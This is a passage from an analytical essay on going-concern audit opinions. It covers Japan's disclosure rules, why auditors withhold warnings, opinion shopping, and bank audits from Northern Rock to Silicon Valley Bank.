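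### Japan's quieter disclosure

Japan has tried to make the warning less abrupt. Since March 2003, companies there have had to publish a note in their accounts if there is substantial doubt about their survival. The number of notes rose quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, partly because auditors interpreted the rules as requiring a note as soon as warning signs appeared, even if management had a plan to deal with them. In 2009, regulators split the disclosure into two levels.

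*The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions* (Enomoto and Asano, 2025) describes Japan's rules. Management and the auditor first ask whether anything raises significant doubt about the company's survival. If so, they consider management's plans. If they expect the plans to resolve the doubt, the company discusses it only in the management commentary in its annual report. This disclosure isn't a going-concern opinion, because nothing appears in the accounts or the audit report. If material uncertainty remains despite the plans, the company must add a note to its accounts and the auditor must draw attention to it in the audit report. American companies, by contrast, now have to describe a serious doubt in the notes to their accounts even if their plans have resolved it.

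Enomoto and Asano studied how much listed companies invested after disclosing a doubt for the first time. They compared these companies with others that had made a loss or spent more cash than their operations brought in, and adjusted for each company's debt, cash, size and usual level of investment. They counted spending on fixed assets, subsidiaries and research as investment, and subtracted the proceeds of asset sales.

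| | Quiet disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Plans should resolve the doubt | Material uncertainty remains |
| Where it appears | Management's commentary | Commentary, accounts and audit report |
| First-time cases, 2010–2020 | 219 | 31 |
| Average investment in the year the report covers | 5.0% of assets | 5.5% of assets |
| Average investment in the following year | 4.1% of assets | 1.3% of assets |
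| Estimated shortfall in the following year | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |

With both groups combined, the shortfall was 1.9 percentage points. The average distressed company invested only 4.2 per cent of its assets, so this is a large cut. Enomoto and Asano attribute it to the cost and difficulty of raising money. They cite a 2009 Japanese article reporting that when a company discloses a doubt, banks often refuse it new loans or demand a guarantee from its parent company.

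The figures for quiet disclosures are less striking than they first appear, because about half of the investment shortfall came before the disclosure. These companies were already investing about 0.9 points less than expected in the year before the annual report came out. Investment was also still low in the first year after companies dropped the disclosure. Lenders may have remembered it, but the companies may equally have still been weak.

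A company may convince its auditor that it will survive by promising to cut spending. If it then invests less, it is carrying out that plan, and might have done so even if it had published nothing. Enomoto and Asano acknowledge that they didn't examine management's plans.

The estimated shortfall after a full disclosure was nearly twice as large as after a quiet one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Enomoto and Asano suggest that lenders and investors don't clearly distinguish between the two. But with only 31 full disclosures, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A few companies that invested heavily also had a lot of influence on the averages. The median company with a full disclosure cut its investment from 1.8 to 0.4 per cent of assets. We therefore don't know whether the quieter form does less harm, as the panel behind Britain's *Sharman Report*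 would have hoped when it criticised all-or-nothing warnings.

### When the bank already knows

About half of the distressed companies had cross-shareholdings with a bank, meaning the company and the bank owned shares in each other. After a disclosure of either kind, investment fell short by 2.6 points at companies without this tie and by about 0.7 points at companies with it. Enomoto and Asano think the shortfall was smaller because such a bank already has private information about the company, so it learns little from a public warning and can go on lending.

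This is one of the more informative results, because it compares companies under the same laws and disclosure rules, but it is fragile. Companies with cross-shareholdings tended to be older and larger, which might itself help them keep investing. When Enomoto and Asano paired each disclosing company with a similar one that had disclosed nothing, the softening effect was significant for only one of their four measures of investment. The shortfall itself also became less certain, and was significant only for spending on fixed assets. Cases where a bank owned shares in the company but the company owned none in the bank showed no reliable difference. If inside knowledge were all that mattered, we might expect this one-way ownership to help as well.

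### Restructuring as a way out

Postponing a new factory may keep a company in business if it is short of cash, so a company that invests less is not necessarily worse off. We need to know what else the company does and whether it survives to judge whether a warning can save it.

Saruyama and Xu (2019), in *Going Concern Notes, Downsizing, and Exit*, examined both questions for listed Japanese companies between March 2003 and February 2009, before the two-level system. At the time, management had to publish a plan for dealing with the problem along with the note, and the auditor had to assess the plan. Of 446 companies publishing a note for the first time, 31 (7 per cent) filed for bankruptcy within a year. There were 26 bankruptcies in 19,863 firm-years without a note (about 0.1 per cent).

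Saruyama and Xu also estimated what would have happened to the 446 companies without the note, giving more weight to the unwarned companies that most resembled them. They put the chance of bankruptcy at 0.8 per cent without a note and 6.7 per cent with one, a difference of 5.9 points. The method still works if either the equation for notes or the equation for outcomes is wrong, provided the other is right. But it assumes that nothing hidden affects both notes and outcomes, so they are wrong to describe it as robust to omitted variables. The estimate is therefore comparable to the American ones that assumed auditors had almost no private information.

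Taken at face value, it would mean that the notes caused about 26 of the 31 bankruptcies. That is hard to believe, because half of the 446 companies had made losses two years running, and 70 per cent had lost so much equity that the law barred them from paying dividends.

In the year after the note, companies restructured, shrinking their total assets by roughly 20 per cent and their workforce by 11 per cent relative to estimates of what they would have done without it. According to those estimates, they would otherwise have made hardly any cuts to either, but would still have reduced their debts by about 9 per cent. After the note, they reduced their debts by roughly another 11 per cent.

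This could save a company. If the furniture maker sold an idle factory for $6 million and used the money to reduce its loan from $20 million to $14 million, the bank might agree to leave the rest in place. A published doubt could make it easier to get such a sale accepted. A manager who has known for months that a plant must close may only be able to close it once everyone else knows how bad the company's situation is. Japanese companies conventionally avoid layoffs until they have made losses for two years in a row, and Saruyama and Xu suggest that the note helps to manage conflicts between employees, shareholders and creditors.

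But the same cuts could be part of a collapse. If the bank calls in its loan, the company may have to sell a good factory cheaply and dismiss its workers, which would also reduce assets, debt and workforce. The evidence on performance is mixed. Sales per yen of assets rose, which suggests that companies sold assets they weren't using. But total sales were about 11 per cent lower than the estimate without a note, and profitability fell by about 2 percentage points, when the model had predicted a recovery of 5 points.

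These figures also leave out most of the companies that failed. Bankrupt companies often don't file accounts on time, and Saruyama and Xu had data on later changes in assets for only 404 of the 446 companies. They don't report whether companies that restructured more were more likely to survive, and one year is a short time to judge a rescue. The nearest evidence is a 1995 American study by Nogler, which they cite. It linked debt restructuring after a going-concern opinion to a later clean audit report. This supports the second half of the argument, that restructuring helps, but doesn't show that the opinion caused the restructuring.

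### Why the countries might differ

The British and Australian studies found no harmful effect, while the German and Belgian ones found one. Method can explain only part of this difference, since Frey used matching and still found an effect. The studies also define failure differently, and the Belgian results, which differ between bankruptcy and liquidation, show that the definition can change the answer.

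Private ownership alone doesn't explain the gap either, because Frey's companies were listed and Gaeremynck and Willekens's were private. Ownership could still affect the gap's size. A private company usually publishes less, so a lender may rely more on the audit report, which would make an opinion more harmful. But its auditor also has more information that outsiders lack, which would widen the gap even if nobody read the report. Hardies and colleagues note that auditors of private Belgian companies face little risk of lawsuits or reputational damage, so they may put less effort into being right. These three influences don't all change the gap in the same direction, and a comparison between countries can't separate them.

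I think loan contracts are the most plausible explanation for harm where it occurs, though the international evidence for them is indirect. Vanstraelen's finding fits this explanation, because Belgian companies depend on debt. Yet the Japanese results suggest that depending on a bank can also protect a company, if the bank knows it well enough not to be alarmed by a public warning. Harm probably depends on whether the lender learns something new from the opinion and whether the contract lets it act. Researchers could test this within one country by comparing equally distressed warned companies whose loans do and do not require a clean audit report, and by recording how well each lender knew the borrower beforehand.

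## Why auditors hold back going-concern opinions

In the two American samples, between 40 and 46 per cent of the companies that went bankrupt had not received a going-concern opinion beforehand. Some of their auditors presumably did not foresee the failure. Others may have had doubts but left them out of the report, either to avoid losing the client or because they feared that the warning would push the company into bankruptcy.

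### The auditor's two costs

An auditor risks lawsuits from investors and the loss of its reputation if it gives a clean report to a company that then fails, but it risks losing the client if it warns about a company that then survives. Under the American standard, the decision should depend only on whether substantial doubt remains. But the standard sets no numerical threshold for that doubt, so both risks can affect the decision.

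*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* turns the trade-off into a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the company fails, M the expected cost to the auditor of a missed failure and F the cost of a false alarm. A correct report of either kind costs nothing extra. Staying silent then has an expected cost of pM, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The two are equal when

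p = F / (M + F)

and the auditor does better to warn whenever the chance of failure is above that.

Suppose the furniture maker's auditor makes $40,000 a year in profit from the audit and hopes to keep the client for another five years, so the client is worth $200,000. If half of all clients leave after a false alarm, F is $100,000. If the company fails without a warning, there is a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit that would cost the auditor $4 million, so M is $400,000. The threshold is 100,000 / (100,000 + 400,000), or 20 per cent.

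As the chance of being sued rises, further increases lower the threshold by less. Doubling the chance from 5 to 10 per cent lowers the threshold from 33 to 20 per cent, while doubling it from 40 to 80 per cent lowers it only from 6 to 3 per cent. Auditors who already expect a lawsuit after every failure they didn't warn about therefore have little reason to respond to tougher courts.

The rule leaves out losses to everyone else. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman studied 572 bankruptcies among Dutch organisations legally required to have an audit. The median bankruptcy affected 82 jobs and left €5.2 million in claims, but a few very large failures raised the averages to 297 jobs and €36.4 million. An auditor that considers only its own costs could warn more or less often than would be best for the public.

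The rule also allows a rough check on how reluctant auditors are to warn. If they warn only above some threshold of risk, the average risk among warned companies must be at least that high. In the narrower American sample, 18.4 per cent of warned companies went bankrupt within a year, so the typical threshold was no higher than that, and auditors must have treated a missed failure as at least 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm. In the Netherlands, Bosman estimates that more than 99 per cent of opinions were false alarms 12 months after the balance sheet date. By the same calculation, auditors there would have treated a missed failure as at least 99 times as bad, which is hard to believe.

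A better explanation is that "substantial doubt" covers more than bankruptcy. Bosman points out that a company may restructure or refinance instead. Auditors also sign their reports some months after the balance sheet date, so a 12-month count from that date covers less than a year after signing. Over 36 months, the estimated share of false alarms falls to 92 per cent. Still, auditors clearly don't wait until failure is more likely than not. If they hold back, they probably do so selectively, because an opinion might hurt an indebted manufacturer but is unlikely to hurt anyone much if the company is tiny and has no revenue or bank loan.

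### When the warning itself may cause the failure

The rule so far treats the company's fate as independent of the report. To drop that assumption, let p be the chance of failure without a warning and d the inducement effect, so the chance of failure with a warning is p + d. Let H be the cost that the auditor attaches to a failure it has caused. The expected cost of warning becomes (1 − p − d)F + dH, and the threshold becomes

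p = [F + d(H − F)] / (M + F)

In the earlier example, the furniture maker had a 30 per cent chance of failing without the opinion and a 50 per cent chance with it, so d is 20 points. The threshold then depends on H:

| Cost to the auditor of causing the failure (H) | Chance of failure above which it warns |
|---|---|
| $0 | 16% |
| $100,000 (same as a false alarm) | 20% |
| $200,000 (all future profit from the client) | 24% |
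| $350,000 | 30% |
| $1 million | 56% |

An auditor who cares only about its own record is more willing to warn if the warning may cause the failure, because a company that fails after a warning doesn't count as a false alarm. The inducement effect makes auditors reluctant only if causing a failure costs them more than a false alarm does. Even an auditor with no sympathy for the client may be in that position, because it is certain to lose a bankrupt client but might keep one that survives a false alarm. That difference is enough to raise the threshold from 20 to 24 per cent. Conscience or the prospect of the owners suing could raise it much further. The furniture maker's auditor stays silent if it puts the cost of causing a failure above $350,000. For a bank, where a warning might start a run, d could be much larger.

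The formula also implies that an auditor could hold back a self-defeating warning, one that helps prevent the failure it predicts, as readily as a self-fulfilling one. If an opinion would lower the furniture maker's risk by 20 points, and the auditor gets no credit for the rescue, the auditor's threshold rises to 24 per cent, because a company that survives can still resent the opinion and hire someone else.

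### Fear of causing the failure

Researchers have long suspected that auditors don't disclose some of their doubts. Kida (1980), in *An Investigation into Auditors Continuity and Related Qualification Judgments*, argued that auditors often recognise a client's difficulties but are reluctant to report them because of other considerations.

Auditors may hold back a going-concern opinion partly because of what they expect to happen if their opinion turns out to be wrong. To test this in Britain, Constantinides and Berry sent questionnaires to 300 auditors, 300 insolvency practitioners and 90 bankers in December 1998 for *The Impact of Expected Outcomes on Going-Concern Opinions* (2003). All three groups thought it worse to give a clean opinion to a company that then fails than to issue a going-concern opinion on one that survives, although the difference was only weakly significant among auditors.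 Respondents' main concerns about a missed failure were having given poor advice and their own and their firm's reputation, while client relationships ranked near the top of their concerns about a false alarm.

Respondents' going-concern opinions did not correlate significantly with the consequences they expected, which Constantinides and Berry take as a sign of professionalism. The evidence for that is thin, because only 22 per cent of the auditors replied, or about 66 people, and some of those returned blank forms. The researchers also had no real audit opinions to study, so they asked whether respondents agreed that a financially distressed firm is not a going concern. That is a poor guide to what an auditor would do with a particular client's loan agreement.

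Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (1997), in *Strategic Auditor Behavior and Going-Concern Decisions*, modelled the problem as a game in which a client can try to avoid a going-concern opinion by changing auditors. In the model, an auditor is less willing to issue the opinion when the client's threat to leave is more credible and when the opinion itself is more likely to cause the client to fail. The client is more willing to leave when a second auditor is likely to judge the case differently. Matsumura and colleagues also predicted that auditors with less reliable forecasts would issue fewer going-concern opinions.

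Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker (2003), in *Going-concern judgments*, then had people play the game. The auditor gave the client a forecast of its survival and announced whether the report would be clean, and the client could respond by switching auditors. They varied the self-fulfilling effect and the accuracy of the forecast. As predicted, the self-fulfilling effect led auditors to issue fewer going-concern opinions and clients to switch more often, especially when the forecasts were inaccurate. The model had also predicted that inaccurate forecasts would lead auditors to give more clean opinions, but they led clients to switch more instead.

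This is good evidence that the prospect of causing a failure can discourage warnings, because the researchers controlled that prospect and nothing about real companies could confound the result. It is much weaker evidence that auditors hold back out of concern for the client. The auditors in the model act in their own financial interest, and the prediction based on that assumption came true. Matsumura and colleagues also worked out how altruistic players would behave, but the fixed strategies they highlight among their participants fit loss avoidance, adversarial play and risk seeking.

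Fear could also act earlier, by changing what the auditor believes. *To what extend is the going concern judgment influenced* reports a laboratory experiment based on a psychological model in which people revise a belief with each new piece of evidence. Good news moves the belief part of the way to certainty, and bad news moves it part of the way to zero. The experimenters varied the order of the evidence and whether the question was about survival or failure, and asked the auditors how strongly they expected a going-concern opinion to help cause the failure it warns about. Those who expected a stronger effect gave more weight to evidence in the company's favour and were less inclined to favour evidence against it.

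Suppose two auditors both start by giving a company a 75 per cent chance of survival. They learn that the bank may extend its loan, and then that a large customer has left. The first auditor responds to the good news by raising the estimate a fifth of the way to 100 per cent, then responds to the bad news by cutting it by a tenth, which leaves a 28 per cent chance of failure. The second auditor, who worries about causing a collapse, raises the estimate two-fifths of the way and then cuts it by a twentieth, which leaves a 19 per cent chance of failure. If the threshold for a going-concern opinion is a 20 per cent chance of failure, only the first auditor would issue one. The second has not suppressed anything and would honestly say so.

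However, the experimenters measured the auditors' expectations rather than assigning them, so auditors who were lenient for some other reason may have adopted the self-fulfilling prophecy as a respectable justification. A later experiment with European auditors, *Can expertise mitigate auditors' unintentional biases?*, found that experience with the specific task reduced the fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy, perhaps because experienced auditors have watched many warned clients survive. If that fear caused many missed failures, we might expect experienced partners to miss fewer. Hardies and colleagues found that they did not, in a study of 1,375 private Belgian companies that ceased to exist within a year of their balance sheet date.

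### Losing the client

An audit firm owes a duty to shareholders and the public, but management sets its pay. Citron and Taffler argue that this conflict is most acute at distressed companies, where the auditor has bad news to disclose. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021) cites a 1998 finding that companies that receive a going-concern opinion and survive are significantly more likely to change auditors for the next audit.

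Some of those companies might have switched auditors anyway, because a struggling company may want a cheaper one. Belgium allows a cleaner comparison because companies there must engage an auditor for three years at a time and can leave much more easily at the end of the term than during it. *Going-concern opinions, auditor switching, and the self-fulfilling prophecy effect* finds that clients who received the opinion in the final year were four times as likely to switch at the end of the term as those who received it in the first two years. Wanting a cheaper auditor wouldn't explain why the year of the opinion mattered so much. Either clients become less upset over time or, by the end of the term, a new clean report has made the old opinion unimportant.

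A company's threat to leave its auditor is only useful if another auditor might be more lenient. Looking for a more lenient auditor is called opinion shopping, and the term also covers keeping the current auditor when a change would make a going-concern opinion more likely. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) summarises a study by Jong-Hag Choi and three colleagues of about 3,560 distressed American companies over nine years. They estimated that 57 per cent of the companies shopped for opinions, and that 16 per cent of these received a going-concern opinion, compared with 28 per cent of the others. Among the 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received a clean report, compared with 19 per cent of the non-shoppers.

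The researchers inferred shopping from companies' choices rather than observing it directly. They used a statistical model to estimate whether a company was more likely to get a clean report by keeping its auditor or replacing it, and counted the company as a shopper if it made the choice with the better odds. A company that kept its auditor out of habit could therefore count as a shopper. The method also partly builds in the result, because companies that make the choice with the better odds should receive fewer going-concern opinions, whatever their reasons.

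Any bankruptcies that the opinions themselves caused would also widen the gap between the bankruptcy figures of 45 and 19 per cent. The fall in missed failures after Belgium's rule change has the same weakness.

The results on misstated accounts are more persuasive. Companies that shopped by switching auditors were more likely than non-shoppers to have misstated their finances, but those that shopped by keeping their auditor were not. According to the American Accounting Association, the researchers think this is because a new auditor has spent money getting to know the client and needs several years of fees to recover it. The audit firms that took on the most switchers also tended to be smaller, with less reputation to lose and less money at risk in a lawsuit. Under the two-cost rule, these firms have a low M, so they warn only when the chance of failure is higher.

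Clients can also ask auditors to soften a going-concern opinion rather than withhold it. Before American rules fixed the wording, some auditors left out the words "substantial doubt" or "going concern", or made the warning conditional. *Auditor Reporting Behavior When GAAS Lack Specificity* (2003) finds that most reports that later rules would have banned contained conditional language and referred to financing. Practising accountants and regulators were concerned that clients were pressing auditors to soften the text. A statement that the company's future depends on a new loan may be accurate, but an auditor can also use it to understate a doubt that the loan will come.

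Many studies have found no sign that auditors are more reluctant to warn the clients that pay them most, as they should be if the loss of fees were the main reason for silence. In Norway, where lawsuits against auditors are rare, Hope and Langli (2010) found no association between fees and going-concern opinions among private companies. America's largest audit firms have even reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office's business. Hardies and colleagues note that studies of the fees auditors earn from other services have found no effect on the accuracy of their opinions.

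These results are evidence against the simple view that auditors sell clean reports, but they don't rule out a commercial motive. A large client's collapse would attract more lawsuits and publicity, so M tends to rise with F. The threshold depends on the ratio between them, so it stays the same if both double. High fees may also reflect extra work on a risky company, which is more likely to deserve a going-concern opinion.

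### Lawsuits, scandals and sanctions

Changes in the law are more informative because they can alter the penalty for missing a failure while leaving the client's value to the auditor much the same. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made it harder for American investors to sue companies and their auditors. The share of bankrupt companies that had received a going-concern opinion then fell from 59 to 45 per cent. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the share rose from 40 to 70 per cent, though the effect later faded.

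Both changes are in the direction the two-cost rule predicts, but comparing bankruptcies before and after an event also picks up changes in which companies fail. Those companies can vary widely in size. *Going Concern Modifications, CPA Firm Size, and the Enron Effect* (2008) covers 1,204 listed companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1997 and 2005, and the 18 largest held 47 per cent of the combined assets. Closer auditing or more nervous lenders could explain the wider bankruptcy gap around 2002, and either could also account for some of the rise after Enron.

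*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* compares regions instead of dates. American federal appeals courts are divided into regional circuits, and a panel of three randomly selected judges hears each case. Earlier research had found that investors' lawsuits were more common, less likely to be dismissed and more expensive to settle in circuits with more liberal judges. The paper measures how liberal a circuit is by the chance that most judges on a panel will be appointees of Democratic presidents. In a large circuit, that chance is 50 per cent if half the judges are Democratic appointees and about 74 per cent if two-thirds are.

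Smaller audit firms were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to distressed companies in liberal circuits than elsewhere, but the Big 4 (the four largest international audit firms) were not. In conservative circuits, smaller firms issued fewer of these opinions than the Big 4, and the gap narrowed as the judges became more liberal. The curved threshold would produce this pattern if the Big 4, which can pay large damages, expected to be sued under any judge when a client failed without a warning. Circuits differ in more than their judges, but the pattern persisted when the researchers matched similar clients and when they followed the same company over time.

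Smaller firms had more false alarms in liberal circuits, and their rate of missed failures did not differ significantly from the Big 4's in either liberal or conservative circuits. Fear of lawsuits seems to have led smaller firms to issue extra opinions defensively, without making them detectably better at identifying the companies that would fail.

In Sweden, the pressure came from a regulator. Investors there rarely sue auditors, but a supervisory board can reprimand or warn them or withdraw their licences. The board issued one sanction over going-concern reporting from 2004 to 2008 and 37 from 2009 to 2013, although its total number of sanctions was about the same in both periods. Auditors of private companies became more likely to issue going-concern opinions, both to companies that went bankrupt and to companies that did not. Large audit firms changed more than small ones, the reverse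 of the American pattern. One possible reason is that Big 4 firms tended to pay auditors less after they were sanctioned. It is hard to tell how much of the change the sanctions caused, because the increase in sanctions began during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious.

### Auditors who did not see it coming

This evidence doesn't prove that an auditor deliberately held back a warning in any particular case. In the narrower American sample, companies without a going-concern opinion had on average a 1.2 per cent chance of going bankrupt within the year. An auditor who didn't care about fees, but issued opinions only when the chance of bankruptcy reached 20 per cent, could have missed most of the 240 that went bankrupt. When failure is rare, many companies that each look fairly safe can produce nearly as many bankruptcies as a few that look terrible.

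Auditors may also overlook information that anyone could find. *social media firm distress and going concern opinions* uses machine learning to measure how pessimistic social media posts are about a company. This pessimism strongly predicted failure, even after allowing for the usual market signals, such as bets against the company's shares. But it had little relation to whether the auditor had issued a going-concern opinion. Auditors who were hiding what they knew might produce the same result, but it seems more likely that they overlooked this information, because it would be a strange coincidence if they hid only what social media users had noticed.

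American auditors have also missed more failures in their early years with a client than in later years. They may not yet know the business well enough to recognise the danger. Or they may be protecting the income from a new client until they recover the cost of winning it, as Choi and his colleagues suggest about auditors who take on opinion shoppers.

Sometimes the public gets no warning because the company has not filed an audit opinion. Bosman found that only 12 per cent of the Dutch companies had filed audited accounts, or a valid exemption, on time in the year before bankruptcy. He identified just 39 missed failures, strictly defined as a clean opinion followed by bankruptcy within 12 months of the balance sheet date. In many other cases, the company had filed no opinion.

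### Can we tell fear from self-interest?

The evidence that auditors respond to consequences for themselves is fairly strong. Studies of real opinions found that reporting moved in the expected direction when Congress, the courts, a scandal or a regulator changed what auditors risked by failing to warn of a collapse. The evidence that auditors fear causing a bankruptcy comes mostly from laboratory experiments. Geiger and colleagues reviewed 172 studies of going-concern opinions, and only 18 were experiments or surveys. Nearly all the rest used records of what auditors had published, which do not show why an auditor stayed silent. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2024) write in *Practitioner Perspectives on Going Concern Opinion Research and Suggestions for Further Study* that researchers rarely discuss their findings with practising auditors.

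Auditors may hold back a going-concern opinion to avoid harming the client's employees or to keep the audit fees. More data of the usual kind won't separate these motives, because an opinion that bankrupts the client both harms its employees and ends the fees. Legal changes don't help much either, since they alter the auditor's risk from failing to warn but leave the lost fees and the harm unchanged. They do show that fear of causing harm is not an absolute barrier. Auditors issued more of these opinions after Enron, even though a published doubt was presumably no safer for a struggling company in 2002 than in 2000. A larger threat to the auditors themselves was enough to outweigh whatever had been holding them back.

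Belgium's three-year audit terms could support a better test. An auditor's risk of dismissal is much higher in the third year than in the second, but lenders have no reason to care which year an opinion comes in. If auditors warned equally distressed clients less often in the third year, the difference would measure the commercial motive. To test for the other motive, researchers could study auditors who already know they are losing the client and have no future fees to protect. If these auditors still warned less often when the client's loan agreement treated a going-concern opinion as a default, they would probably be worried about the client, or about its owners suing them.

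Until someone does this, we can say only that fear of causing a failure probably contributes to some decisions to hold back an opinion, and that nobody knows how many. The number matters because the choice of remedy depends on the auditor's motive. Longer fixed terms would make it safer to displease management, but would not help an auditor who is afraid of ruining the company. Heavier penalties for missed failures would produce more opinions whatever the motive, including opinions on companies that a warning would destroy, as the auditor had feared.

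## Bank audits when a warning could start a run

Banks are the hardest case for an auditor because their main creditors are depositors, who can withdraw their money immediately. The furniture maker could try to negotiate with its lender, but thousands of depositors can't negotiate together, and each has a reason to withdraw before the others do.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors £100 million. It has £10 million in cash and £98 million in loans that borrowers will repay over many years, but if it has to sell loans in a hurry it gets only 80p in the pound. If depositors withdraw £30 million, the bank uses its cash, sells £25 million of loans to raise the other £20 million, and has £73 million of loans left to cover the remaining £70 million of deposits. If they withdraw £50 million, it has to sell £50 million of loans and has only £48 million left to cover £50 million. The bank can no longer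 cover its remaining deposits once withdrawals pass £42 million. A depositor who expects withdrawals to stay below that can safely wait, and one who expects them to go higher should get out early. Either expectation can come true because depositors act on it. A going-concern opinion could move everyone from expecting low withdrawals to expecting high ones, since each depositor would know that the others had heard about it.

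KPMG, one of the Big Four audit firms, made much the same point in evidence for the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's report *Auditors* (2011), saying that a bank is a going concern only while confidence in it lasts. If a warning is certain to destroy the bank, the cost of causing a failure replaces the cost of a false alarm in the auditor's two-cost rule. An auditor that thought causing a collapse was nine times as bad as failing to warn of one would stay silent unless the bank had at least a 90 per cent chance of failing without the warning.

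A warning about one bank may also damage others. In November 2008, KPMG's British chairman, John Griffith-Jones, wrote to the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, that "uncertainty in one bank could cause uncertainty in other banks", according to Accountancy Age's *Big Four warned Darling of banking collapse risk* (2010). The inducement effect on the named bank is therefore only part of the harm.

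### Clean reports in Britain before the crash

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, relied heavily on borrowing from financial markets. Its share of the country's net mortgage lending rose from 11.2 per cent in 2004 to 18.9 per cent in the first half of 2007. Its auditor, PwC, finished the audit for 2006 in January 2007 and found nothing to report about the bank's survival. Later that year, the markets Northern Rock depended on closed. On September 11, PwC told the Financial Services Authority, which then supervised banks, that it was concerned about the bank's survival. Two days later, the bank asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The news got out, and depositors queued outside Northern Rock's branches the next day.

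A few months later, the auditors of the other large banks gave them clean reports for 2007. PwC told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that these banks could still get short-term funding at the end of the year and that markets seemed to be easing in February 2008. KPMG said there was too little evidence of a material uncertainty. Deloitte had taken some comfort from what the Treasury and the Bank of England did after Northern Rock's collapse, and said nobody had predicted how badly the markets would seize up later in 2008.

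The committee thought a going-concern warning was "clearly warranted in several cases". It conjectured that auditors might understandably have held back for fear of a run, but the auditors said they had not thought a warning was justified.

Britain's Financial Reporting Council investigated one of these audits, KPMG's going-concern work on the 2007 accounts of HBOS, a bank that taxpayers later had to rescue. In *Closure of investigation into KPMG’s audit of HBOS plc* (2017), it announced that there was no realistic prospect of a tribunal ruling against KPMG, because the work had not fallen significantly short of the expected standard. This decision about professional conduct doesn't settle whether HBOS should have had a warning, because a competent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion.

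### The Treasury's assurance

By the end of 2008, several large British banks could not have survived without state support. The Big Four audit firms approached the chancellor, and on December 16 their senior partners met Lord Myners, the minister responsible for financial services. John Connolly of Deloitte later told the committee that everyone recognised the banks would be going concerns only if that support was coming. He said the auditors would have given a different opinion if they had concluded it was not.

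Myners wrote the next day that the government was "committed to taking whatever action is necessary to maintain financial stability" and to protecting depositors and taxpayers. He did not promise to save any particular bank or its shareholders. The government's schemes to put capital into banks, lend them cash and guarantee their debts gave the auditors firmer evidence. Together with Myners's statement, the schemes persuaded the auditors that the banks' survival was not in significant doubt, and they signed clean reports in early 2009.

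These reports are easier to defend than the ones for 2007. The support existed, and an auditor judging whether a bank can pay its debts has to count the money available to it. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) also described the support in its accounts and referred to it in its going-concern statement, so a careful reader could see that the bank depended on the state. A senior Big Four auditor said in Accountancy Age's *Banks and their auditors* (2010) that if the profession had started modifying banks' reports, people would have been pushing wheelbarrows of goods to barter by the end of the week. That prediction can't be checked, but confidence was already so low that a run was a reasonable fear.

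The committee objected that auditors should never treat a bailout as decisive, because they would then clear a bank that they would warn about if it were any other kind of company. It also complained that the contact came so late. Myners had offered to keep talking about the year-end accounts, but said the auditors never asked for another meeting.

The auditors' main defence was that the law required little of them. Griffith-Jones told the committee that an auditor's primary role was to "count the score" at the end of the year, not to forecast profits or assess how risky a business was. The committee accepted that auditors may have done their duty in the strict legal sense, but called the defence "disconcertingly complacent". It considered them culpable whether they had failed to notice the growing dangers or had noticed them and not told the supervisor. When the House of Lords debated *Auditors*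 (2012), one peer thought such strong criticism unfair. Griffith-Jones's argument has some force for most of an audit, which covers the past year, but it is weak for the going-concern judgment, which is about the future.

### Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served American technology start-ups and their investors. KPMG signed a clean report on its accounts on February 24, 2023. On March 8 the bank announced that it was raising emergency capital, and within 48 hours depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion. SVB collapsed 14 days after KPMG signed the report.

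SVB had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and their market value fell when rates rose. Accounting rules allow a bank to record bonds at cost if it intends and is able to hold them until they are repaid. At the end of 2022, SVB recorded such bonds at $91.3 billion when they were worth $76.2 billion. The $15.1 billion difference was nearly as large as the bank's shareholders' equity of about $16 billion.

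KPMG's lead partner, Jack Pohlman, argued that the bonds were government-backed, paid interest reliably and would eventually be repaid in full, so the loss would reverse. But the loss would reverse for SVB, as the accounting assumed, only if depositors stayed. If enough of them left, SVB would have to sell the bonds and take the loss, which would give the remaining depositors a reason to leave too.

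The American standard required KPMG to assess whether there was substantial doubt that SVB could pay its debts as they came due over the next year without drastic steps such as selling a large part of its assets outside its ordinary business. For this assessment, KPMG answered "no" to all 64 warning signs on a checklist. In *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations argue that at least six answers should have been "yes".

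| Warning sign | What the Senate staff found | KPMG's answer to them |
|---|---|---|
| Significant fall in the value of assets that generate cash | Bonds worth $15.1 billion less than recorded | The fall did not affect the cash they paid |
| Abrupt change in senior management | No chief risk officer for eight months | Not abrupt, because she stayed on as a consultant |
| Exposure to volatile markets | Global funding for start-ups fell 35 per cent in 2022 | SVB's own results were consistent |
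| Fundamental change in the industry | Venture capital was in sharp decline | "No" was right in context |
| Regulatory inquiries | The Federal Reserve was examining its management and planned enforcement action | "No" was right in context |
| Share price down more than 20 per cent | Down 66 per cent in 2022 | A documentation error |

Answering "yes" would not have obliged KPMG to issue a going-concern opinion, but KPMG would have had to explain why the problem did not threaten the bank. It avoided that by answering "no". The share price was public, and short sellers had been warning about the bond losses since January, so a going-concern opinion would have added little to what was known about either. But it would have shown depositors that the auditor took the danger seriously.

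KPMG also told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the bank's regulators had thought it unlikely to fail, and that a report without a going-concern warning is no assurance that a bank will survive. The standard supports the second point, though many depositors probably didn't read the report that way.

A warning in the audit opinion on February 24 might just have started the run two weeks earlier. A warning the previous year would have left more time to raise capital, but KPMG signed that year's audit report before most of the rise in interest rates, when a warning would have been much harder to justify.

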